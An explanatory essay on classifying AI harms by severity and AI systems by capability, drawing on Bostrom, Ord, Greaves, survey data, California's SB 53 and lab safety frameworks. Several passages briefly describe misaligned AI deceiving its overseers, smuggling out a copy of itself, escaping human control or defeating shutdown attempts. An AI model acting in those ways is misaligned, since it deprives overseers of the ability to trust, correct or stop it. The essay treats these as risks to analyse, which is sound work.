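# Telling existential risk from ordinary AI risk, and artificial general intelligence from superintelligence

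## Two distinctions and why they get mixed up

Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) differ enormously in scale. An ordinary AI harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, may be grave for the people affected, but it is limited in extent and society can recover from it. An existential catastrophe ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. AI systems also differ widely in capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far above human ability across virtually all domains. How bad an outcome would be and how capable an AI would have to be to cause it are separate questions, but public debate often confuses them.

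AGI and existential risk were both in the news in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Five days later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a rival company, accusing both firms of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By 17 September American local television had also covered the warning (Brown 2026, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

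Neither claim implies the other. Brockman's claim was about what a machine can do, and extinction follows only with further premises, such as that the machine has aims its makers did not intend and that people could not stop it from acting on them. The warnings do not depend on AGI having arrived. Hubinger's worry was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon told CNN that the frightening prospect was AI making itself more intelligent, not what the models can do now. So a person can accept or reject the warning whether they think Astra is AGI or falls well short of it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the warning but still thinks AI is dangerous.

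### What a risk claim has to specify

A complete claim about AI risk specifies how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, how soon it would come, what kind of system would cause it, and by what route. Hubinger's short post specified more or less all five (everyone dies, more than 10%, within a decade, superintelligence, a failure of alignment). Most claims leave some out. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke that same week of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", without giving a number. Humans could lose control of their future for good and go on living, which might well be an existential catastrophe but would not be extinction. Yet his words appeared under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more careful, saying he did not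 know the probability of literal extinction but saw a number of ways AI could go poorly for humanity.

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century, an estimate that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) cite in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. Hubinger's claim is much stronger, though the figure is similar, because it covers a shorter period and fewer outcomes. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would come to about 1% a year, while 10% over a century would come to about 0.1%. Ord's figure also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

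### "Near-term or long-term" is another question

For years researchers divided their field into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, and it is tempting to read those labels as "ordinary" and "existential". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the labels mixed four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
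- **Impacts:** whether it is with immediate effects on society or with effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether the concern takes in effects at every scale or gives priority to the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and a single author could switch between them without saying so. One guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

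Extremity comes closest to the difference between ordinary and existential risk, but doesn't match it exactly, because an existential catastrophe must be permanent as well as huge, and permanence falls under impacts. The dimensions can easily vary independently. Hubinger's warning is near in time, extreme in scale, uncertain, and about a kind of AI more advanced than today's. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that present-day algorithms perpetuate could have very long-lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Their question connects current systems to distant impacts, and researchers who sort everything into two categories tend to miss it.

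Mixing up the dimensions has also confused debates. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being imminent. Etzioni had used evidence about timing in a dispute about severity. Expectations about timing have changed a lot since then, but this does not make Bostrom's argument about severity stronger or weaker. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and tractable work on the problem was at the time.

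The distinctions are easy to mix up because the more severe harms are also less certain. Ordinary harms from current systems have already happened, so people can study them, but nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so claims about one rest on argument and extrapolation. Researchers who care most about certainty tend to form a separate camp from those who care most about severity. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was questioning how certain the risk is and whether anyone can do useful work on it yet, not how bad the outcome would be.

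### Routes and expected value

The remedy for a harm depends on how the harm comes about. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) illustrate misuse with a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. They illustrate misalignment with a system that gives its human overseers convincing answers it knows, in a broad sense of "know", to be wrong. A developer can counter misuse by restricting access and watching for bad actors. These measures do little against misalignment because the adversary is the system itself, so Shah, Irpan and colleagues propose guarding against it as a computer-security team would guard against an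 untrusted insider.

They name two more routes, mistakes and structural risks. In a mistake, the system does harm without realizing it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Real cases can combine routes. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself. They count something as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent, which leaves out a government that builds an AI system to do harm, a case the broader definition of misuse covers.

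Work to reduce one risk from AGI can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but they also think that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by the people it serves. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse, although they argue that an alignment method need not do so in principle. "AGI is dangerous" can therefore refer to either misalignment or misuse, and the remedies for the two partly conflict.

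People often compare risks that differ in both severity and probability by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of a million deaths and a 99% chance of none comes to 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000 expected deaths. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, following Bostrom, use this reasoning to explain why an existential risk can deserve attention even if it is unlikely, since the loss is so large that even a small cut in its probability is very valuable. For the same reason, anyone who counts a recoverable disaster as an existential one may get the expected value wrong by many orders of magnitude, even with a careful estimate of the probability.

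### A grid of systems and harms

A grid with systems down the side and harms across the top has nine cells. "Current AI" means systems already in use that fall short of AGI, including narrow tools built for one job. If Brockman is right about Astra, the newest models belong in the next row, AGI. The middle column covers serious worldwide harm from which humanity recovers.

| | Ordinary harm | Catastrophic harm | Existential harm |
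|---|---|---|---|
| **Current AI** | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | A group makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help and starts a pandemic that humanity survives | Rivalry over AI helps bring on a great-power war, and civilization never recovers |
| **AGI** | An AI agent running a power grid burns out a line and causes an outage | Attackers use an AGI to disable critical infrastructure around the world | An AGI with unintended aims escapes human control for good |
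| **Superintelligence** | | | A self-improving system defeats every attempt to stop it, and humanity dies out |

The top right cell, which many readers would expect to be empty, contains the existential risk factors described by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. These factors make an existential catastrophe more likely or leave humanity less able to respond to one, but are not existential catastrophes themselves. One of their examples is an "AI cold war" that raises the chance of armed conflict between states and diverts resources from other dangers. They wrote in 2022 about systems far weaker than those of 2026, and present the idea as a hypothesis about causal pathways.

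Current AI could contribute to extinction more directly through weapons. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list accidents and misuse, above all with biological and chemical weapons, as one of the two main pathways to extinction in the literature. They cite an experiment in which researchers got a very narrow AI system, made for designing medicines, to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, let alone extinction. An engineered pathogen could belong in the middle or right-hand column, depending on whether humanity recovers.

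A risk can also grow without moving down the rows. A RAND report found that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if militaries build AI into the chain of decision, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The danger could then rise even if the AI did not improve.

The two blanks in the bottom row reflect the usual argument about superintelligence. As Swoboda and colleagues present it, a misaligned superintelligence could foresee and counter any human attempt to regain control, so the harm would not stay recoverable. A superintelligence could in principle make a small, harmless mistake, but the warnings about superintelligence don't concern mistakes of that kind.

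The difference between the rows also matters in practice. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Their strategy could fully achieve its aims and still not answer Hubinger's complaint, which was about superintelligence, the row below.

### Loose words on both sides

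People who write about AI risk often switch from one kind of risk to another without saying so. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it is frequently unclear whether "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" name different categories or the same one, both among those who argue that AI poses an existential risk and among their critics. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of the danger, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and has criticized the focus on existential risk, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". He contrasts them all with "immediate" and "tangible" risks, which combines differences in severity, timing and certainty into a single distinction. The evidence comes from a handful of prominent texts, which show that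 both camps do this but not how common it is.

Swoboda and colleagues' remedy is to use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, since most of the debate is about extinction. This is simple, but it leaves out a permanent worldwide tyranny, which might destroy nearly as much of humanity's future. Calling the narrower idea "extinction risk" avoids this problem.

People also confuse AGI with superintelligence. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or else something like consciousness. But how well a system performs is a separate measure from how many kinds of task it can handle. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean superintelligence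 will think Brockman announced that what Hubinger fears is already here.

Taking the questions in order avoids the confusion. The first step is to classify the outcome by how far the harm would spread and whether humanity could recover from it. The second is to classify the system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well. The third is to work out what sort of AI the argument requires to reach the outcome it describes. Comparing priorities comes last, because an expected-value estimate depends on how well the outcome and its cause have been described.

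## Deciding whether an outcome would be existential

Whether an outcome is existential depends on how much of humanity's future it would permanently destroy. It need not kill anyone, and even killing billions of people would not be enough by itself. Philosophers have tried since 2002 to define this precisely, but their definitions disagree about some important cases, including some of the AI takeovers that people worry about.

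### Bostrom's definitions and Ord's

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. A person can endure a stolen car, and a country can endure a recession. A genocide is "terminal" for the people it destroys. So is a life sentence for a prisoner, because terminal harm includes permanent damage that prevents people from living the sort of life they aspire to. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole with terminal harm, an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

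By this standard, a conventional world war, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and ten years of worldwide Nazi-style rule are not existential, because humanity could eventually recover from each of them. Bostrom wanted a separate category because people have learned to manage other dangers by trial and error, which doesn't work for a disaster that allows no second try.

A risk can be real even if the catastrophe turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew at the time.

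Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording of the definition in two ways. First, extinction had to be "premature". Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and that is no catastrophe if people have achieved most of what they could by then. Second, the other half of the definition became the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes explicit that a rich and powerful civilization can still be a failure. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines replace humans and build an enormously wealthy society but have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

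The 2013 paper also measures success by technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity can fail by dying out before reaching maturity, by surviving but never reaching it, by reaching it in a form that is bad beyond repair, or by reaching it in a good form and then ruining its prospects.

Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", is the shortest. He does not mention extinction separately, since extinction would destroy that potential anyway, and he leaves out technological maturity. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization survives with little or no value as existential catastrophes. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the definitions, points out that Ord's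 "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. Replacement by AI would therefore not automatically be a catastrophe on his definition.

### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which step is bigger. With a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths. If only the number of deaths matters, the first step is 99 times as bad as the second.

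Parfit expected most people to judge this way and thought they were badly wrong. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, but extinction would also prevent everything that might have followed. This is the main argument for treating existential outcomes as a separate category. If Parfit is wrong, extinction differs from smaller disasters only in size.

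Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about most people. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Other participants then ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, with extinction worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

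The question had five versions. One replaced people with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilize people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity would enjoy a very long and much happier future unless it died out. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, with each version's total sample size in brackets.

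| Version | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose top cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people believe. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims and gave little thought to the long term. The zebra and sterilization versions fit this explanation, since both make the immediate harm less vivid, although the sterilization result in the US sample fell just short of statistical significance. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit.

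It is less clear that people would agree with him if they thought harder. The utopia version supplies the premise his argument needs, a long and excellent future. Participants who then agreed with him showed that the premise matters to them, but not that they believe it. The 183 Americans in the first study expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. The experimenters concluded in the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) that lay views on the badness of extinction may be fairly unstable.

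### How much has to be lost

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) starts from the simplest definition, on which only extinction counts. The extinction has to be premature, as Bostrom said. But the things that make human survival valuable might carry on if humans evolved into another species, or if intelligent, sentient machines took their place. Greaves therefore counts the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

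Counting only extinction as existential leaves out futures that seem about as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years, using mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Then a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption was the existential catastrophe, even though the regime's takeover had already done most of the damage.

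Greaves next considers a definition based on the value actually lost, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody can be sure at the time which events qualify. A dictatorship that looks permanent might fall after twenty years, in which case it was never an existential catastrophe. The definition can also include ordinary acts, since helping someone across the road could change which people are later born and so lead, a century later, to a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little odd to call the help an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think this refutes the definition.

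The third approach, which she prefers, looks at expected value, so that an event counts by what it does to humanity's prospects. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

The left side is the expected loss from C. The bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction, which Greaves uses as her measure of the value of humanity's future. α is the fraction of that value that must be lost for C to count as existential. She suggests 0.9 but says 0.5 would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague on this point. Some AI laws set thresholds in deaths or injuries, which officials can count, but α is a matter of judgment. Someone who says that an existential catastrophe destroys "most" of the future's value has in effect chosen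 0.5. Ord wanted the threshold left vague, but Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", which sounds closer to 0.9.

### A takeover and a pandemic

Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 and extinction would reduce it to 0. To be existential, a catastrophe must then reduce the expected value by more than 50 if α is 0.5, or by more than 90 if α is 0.9. The choice of scale is arbitrary because only the differences matter.

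Now suppose a group uses AI to seize control of the world. There is an 80% chance that its rule is permanent and leaves a future worth 10, and a 20% chance that people overthrow the group and recover fully. The expected value after the takeover is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, so the loss is 72. The takeover is existential at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9.

At the lower threshold, the takeover would qualify as existential if the chance of permanence were above about 56%. At the higher threshold, it could never qualify, because even a takeover certain to last would cause a loss of exactly 90, and the test requires a loss of more than 90. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a takeover and on how bad life under it would be, but still disagree about whether to call it existential.

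If the regime later crushes the last possible resistance, the expected value falls again, from 28 to 10. This fall removes 64% of the remaining value, so at α = 0.5 it is a second existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this result. They call the opposite case, in which people escape and the value rises from 28 back to 100, an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

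By contrast, suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse worth 0, and that humanity otherwise recovers fully. Leaving aside the near-term deaths, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. The loss of 1 is far below either threshold, so the pandemic is not itself an existential catastrophe, but it carries a 1% existential risk. If the collapse happened, it would be the existential catastrophe.

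Researchers sometimes confuse an existential risk with an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis cites a paper that gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of extinction, so the figure is presumably the chance of extinction itself.

The takeover example also shows why Greaves prefers expected value to "potential". If potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has not reduced it, because full recovery remains possible. Greaves describes a dictatorship with only about a 1% chance of ever falling. It would also leave the best possible future open, yet it is plainly the kind of disaster that should count as existential. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could leaves out much of what makes permanent dictatorships frightening,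 which is that people would not act that way. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, takes account of how likely each future is, and so amounts to expected value.

### The secret lock-in

The word "given" in the formula causes a further problem. Learning of an event can lower expectations because the event makes the future worse, or because it reveals that the future was already worse than people thought.

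Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls "secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. People organize a resistance, hoping to overthrow the dictatorship within their lifetimes. At first, only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, but everyone else later finds out.

Suppose people had put the chance of permanence at 20%, with the same values as before. They would have expected a future worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82 before the discovery and 10 after it. The drop of 72 is about 88% of 82, so with ordinary conditional probabilities the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5. That seems wrong, because people only learned of a catastrophe that had already happened.

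Greaves's solution is to replace ordinary conditioning with "counterfactual imaging". Conditioning updates on everything an event reveals, whereas imaging considers what the future would be like if the event happened and changes only what the event would bring about. Finding evidence of a lock-in does not cause one, so the chance of permanence stays at 20% and the expected value stays at 82. Some of the probability now falls on worlds in which the evidence is misleading. A permanent takeover leaves a value of 10, a loss of 90 from the original 100, whether or not anyone knows it is permanent.

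She thinks this matters little in practice, since counting the discovery as a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to use resources badly. But it does help in thinking about AI. A test revealing that a widely used system has dangerous aims would be terrible news, but the danger existed before the test, and people may now be able to do something about it.

Greaves also adds a requirement that the loss be permanent. Otherwise a short period of suffering could qualify if it was bad enough. In her example, a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, then dies, and life goes back to normal. The total loss could be as great as the loss from extinction. But the real dangers are not like this, and she thinks the concept is more useful if it covers only losses that last for the rest of humanity's future.

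### Disagreements about value

The formula makes the threshold explicit, but someone still has to decide what the possible futures are worth. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), who worked at existential risk institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, argue that the standard definitions assume an unusual answer without stating it. They trace these definitions to the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of moving beyond human biology, a version of utilitarianism that seeks as much total well-being as possible, and the view that the far future has overwhelming moral weight.

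Their best example is a world where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's 2013 classification counts this as permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Under Greaves's test, the answer depends on who is judging. Someone who thinks nearly all the value lies in settling other galaxies might put this world at 1 out of 100, which makes it existential at either threshold, while someone who cares most about justice and a livable planet might put it at 95, even if both put extinction at 0.

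Ord tries to stay neutral by not saying exactly what humanity's potential is. He proposes that people first make the world safe from existential risk and then take their time deciding together what to aim for, which he calls the "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. Even calling a future a dystopia requires a moral judgment. They add that an abstract definition can make the values behind it harder to see, whereas Bostrom at least states his openly.

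Cremer and Kemp are right about the stagnant world, and anyone who calls it an existential catastrophe should say what values that assumes. Their objection is weaker for the cases that come up most in arguments about AI, such as the death of everyone or a brutal regime that never ends. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter. Bostrom acknowledges that calling something an existential catastrophe is partly a value judgment, and compares the concept to "democracy". People can disagree about whether some countries are democracies and still agree about clear cases.

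A harder problem is that some people do not think extinction would be so bad. On the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, premature extinction is an enormous loss. The implications of "person-affecting" views are less clear. On these views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Other philosophers care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness. Some think humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better without humans.

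Many members of the public are unsure too. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans about extinction within the next hundred years. About 69% said it would be bad, 6% or 7% said it would be good, and 25% said neither. A sample of 143 people in China gave similar answers. These online samples are small, but they suggest that a sizable minority does not assume extinction would be bad.

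Such views change which outcomes count as existential under the formula. For someone who values only the lives of people alive now, a disaster that kills 80% of them before humanity recovers is a loss of roughly 80 out of 100. It is therefore existential at α = 0.5, although it would not be on Parfit's view. For someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement, the right side of the formula is negative, so even an event that changes nothing counts as existential. Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and says that anyone who disagrees would need a different benchmark.

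Bostrom's position on this seems to have shifted. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's choice to end itself should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe but left open whether all of them would be bad. He said such a catastrophe might even be good if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. The later position lets people with different values agree on whether something was an existential catastrophe even if they disagree about how much it matters.

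### "Extinction" or "existential"

Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which would avoid much of this. They know that philosophers such as Ord use the term more broadly. Their example from the AI debate is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which does not define the term and concentrates on AI disempowering humanity in ways that ultimately lead to extinction.

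This view has some merit, because whether everyone has died is a question of fact, while the value of a stagnant world is not. The broad term also misleads people. Cremer and Kemp report that the media have repeatedly presented Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes as the chance of extinction alone. The word "existential" is also an odd fit. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objects that an "existential catastrophe" could be a civilization that survives until the end of the universe, but with much less well-being than it might have had.

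But these complaints are about the word, and the wider concept is still useful. Greaves partly sympathizes with them, but she thinks they show at most that the concept needs a better name. Some people who doubt that extinction would be terrible still want to prevent a permanent tyranny, so a definition limited to extinction would leave out the outcome they fear most. Narrowing "existential" would also make two decades of writing harder to read, because Bostrom and Ord both use it in the broad sense.

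Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the plain term "extinction risk" for the narrower idea, because everyone understands it. When people would survive the outcome, anyone who calls it existential should also say what they think would be left, how likely recovery is, and how large a loss must be to count as existential.

Paul Christiano's warning of an "irreversible loss of control" shows why, since it leaves open what kind of life people would have afterwards. If AI systems permanently took control and left humanity a future worth 60 out of 100, the loss would be 40, which is not existential under either threshold. If they left a future worth 5, the loss would be 95, which is existential under both.

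## Grading harms that fall short of existential

People use the word "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. Under California law, a risk of seriously injuring 51 people can be catastrophic. Philosophers also use the word for a pandemic that kills several billion people before humanity recovers. Anyone told that an AI system poses a catastrophic risk needs to know which definition the speaker is using.

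### Global catastrophic risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, loosely defines its subject as risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. It gives examples instead of a cut-off. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would count even if some regions escaped it. The book leaves the thousandfold range between these examples vague.

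Global catastrophes and existential catastrophes overlap. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be both, while a pandemic that killed 10 million people would normally be only a global catastrophe, because humanity would recover. An outcome could also be existential without being a global catastrophe in the ordinary sense, as some people would say of Cremer and Kemp's fair but stagnant world.

### The legal thresholds

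Three American states have adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but only California's law, SB 53, is in force. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's and New York's laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

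The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

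- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law disagree about how these parts fit together. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four parallel items, as if any one of them were enough. Summaries by two law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine and Cooley (*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), treat the three kinds of conduct as ways of reaching the threshold.

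The law firms are right, because the statute requires the deaths or damage to be "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model" doing one of the three things. A model's brief escape from its developer's control would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if nobody could foresee serious harm from it. Mass death caused in some other way would not count either. If an AI agent running a power grid accidentally caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the accident would probably fall outside the definition because it involved no weapon, crime or escape. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, regardless of how many people it kills.

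The number 50 is arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed in a California State Assembly committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's legislators first used their own term, "critical harm", and then replaced it with California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share prices does not count as damage toward the $1 billion threshold.

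The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" instead and sets no death threshold for it. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A campaign to manipulate an election could therefore be a systemic risk in Europe even if it physically hurt no one. It would not be a catastrophic risk in California, because manipulation is not one of the three routes.

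### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, sets the bar for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy on the most serious risks, sets a much higher bar. There, "severe harm" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a risk could be catastrophic under the first and still fall below the second's bar for severe harm. The higher figures may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way.

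Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, used almost the same figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It also introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

Levels of this kind grade models, not harms, by what a model could do and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, not that it had attacked anyone.

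### One scale for all of them

The table compares these thresholds with the death of everyone alive, assuming a world population of 8.3 billion. In the table, "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion. The two state laws and OpenAI's definition of severe harm also count serious injuries.

| Threshold or outcome | People | Money | People, as a multiple of 50 |
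|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 1 |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | At least 2,000 | At least $200 billion | 40 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: too small to be global | 10,000 | $10 billion | 200 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: large enough to be global | 10 million | $10 trillion | 200,000 |
| Parfit's war that kills 99% of people | 8.2 billion | | 164 million |
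| Everyone dies | 8.3 billion | | 166 million |

At one death per second, it would take less than a minute to reach 50 deaths and about 263 years to reach 8.3 billion, which would be extinction. Measured in multiples, most of that range lies below 10 million deaths, the level at which Bostrom and Ćirković would certainly call a catastrophe global. Ten million deaths is 200,000 times as many as 50, and extinction is 830 times as many as 10 million.

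Disasters can rank differently by deaths than by economic damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is lower in deaths than Bostrom and Ćirković's earthquake example, but at least 20 times higher in dollars. Death counts are also a poor guide at the top of the scale. Parfit's two wars have almost the same death toll, but humanity could recover from only one of them. Counting deaths also leaves out the harm of a permanent tyranny that kills few people.

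### How to grade a harm

Four questions are enough to grade most cases.

1. **Extent:** how many people does the harm reach, and over how much of the world?
2. **Severity:** how badly does it hurt each of them?
3. **Reversibility:** how much of the damage can anyone undo?
4. **Who can recover:** can the victims themselves recover, or only their company, their country, or humanity as a whole?

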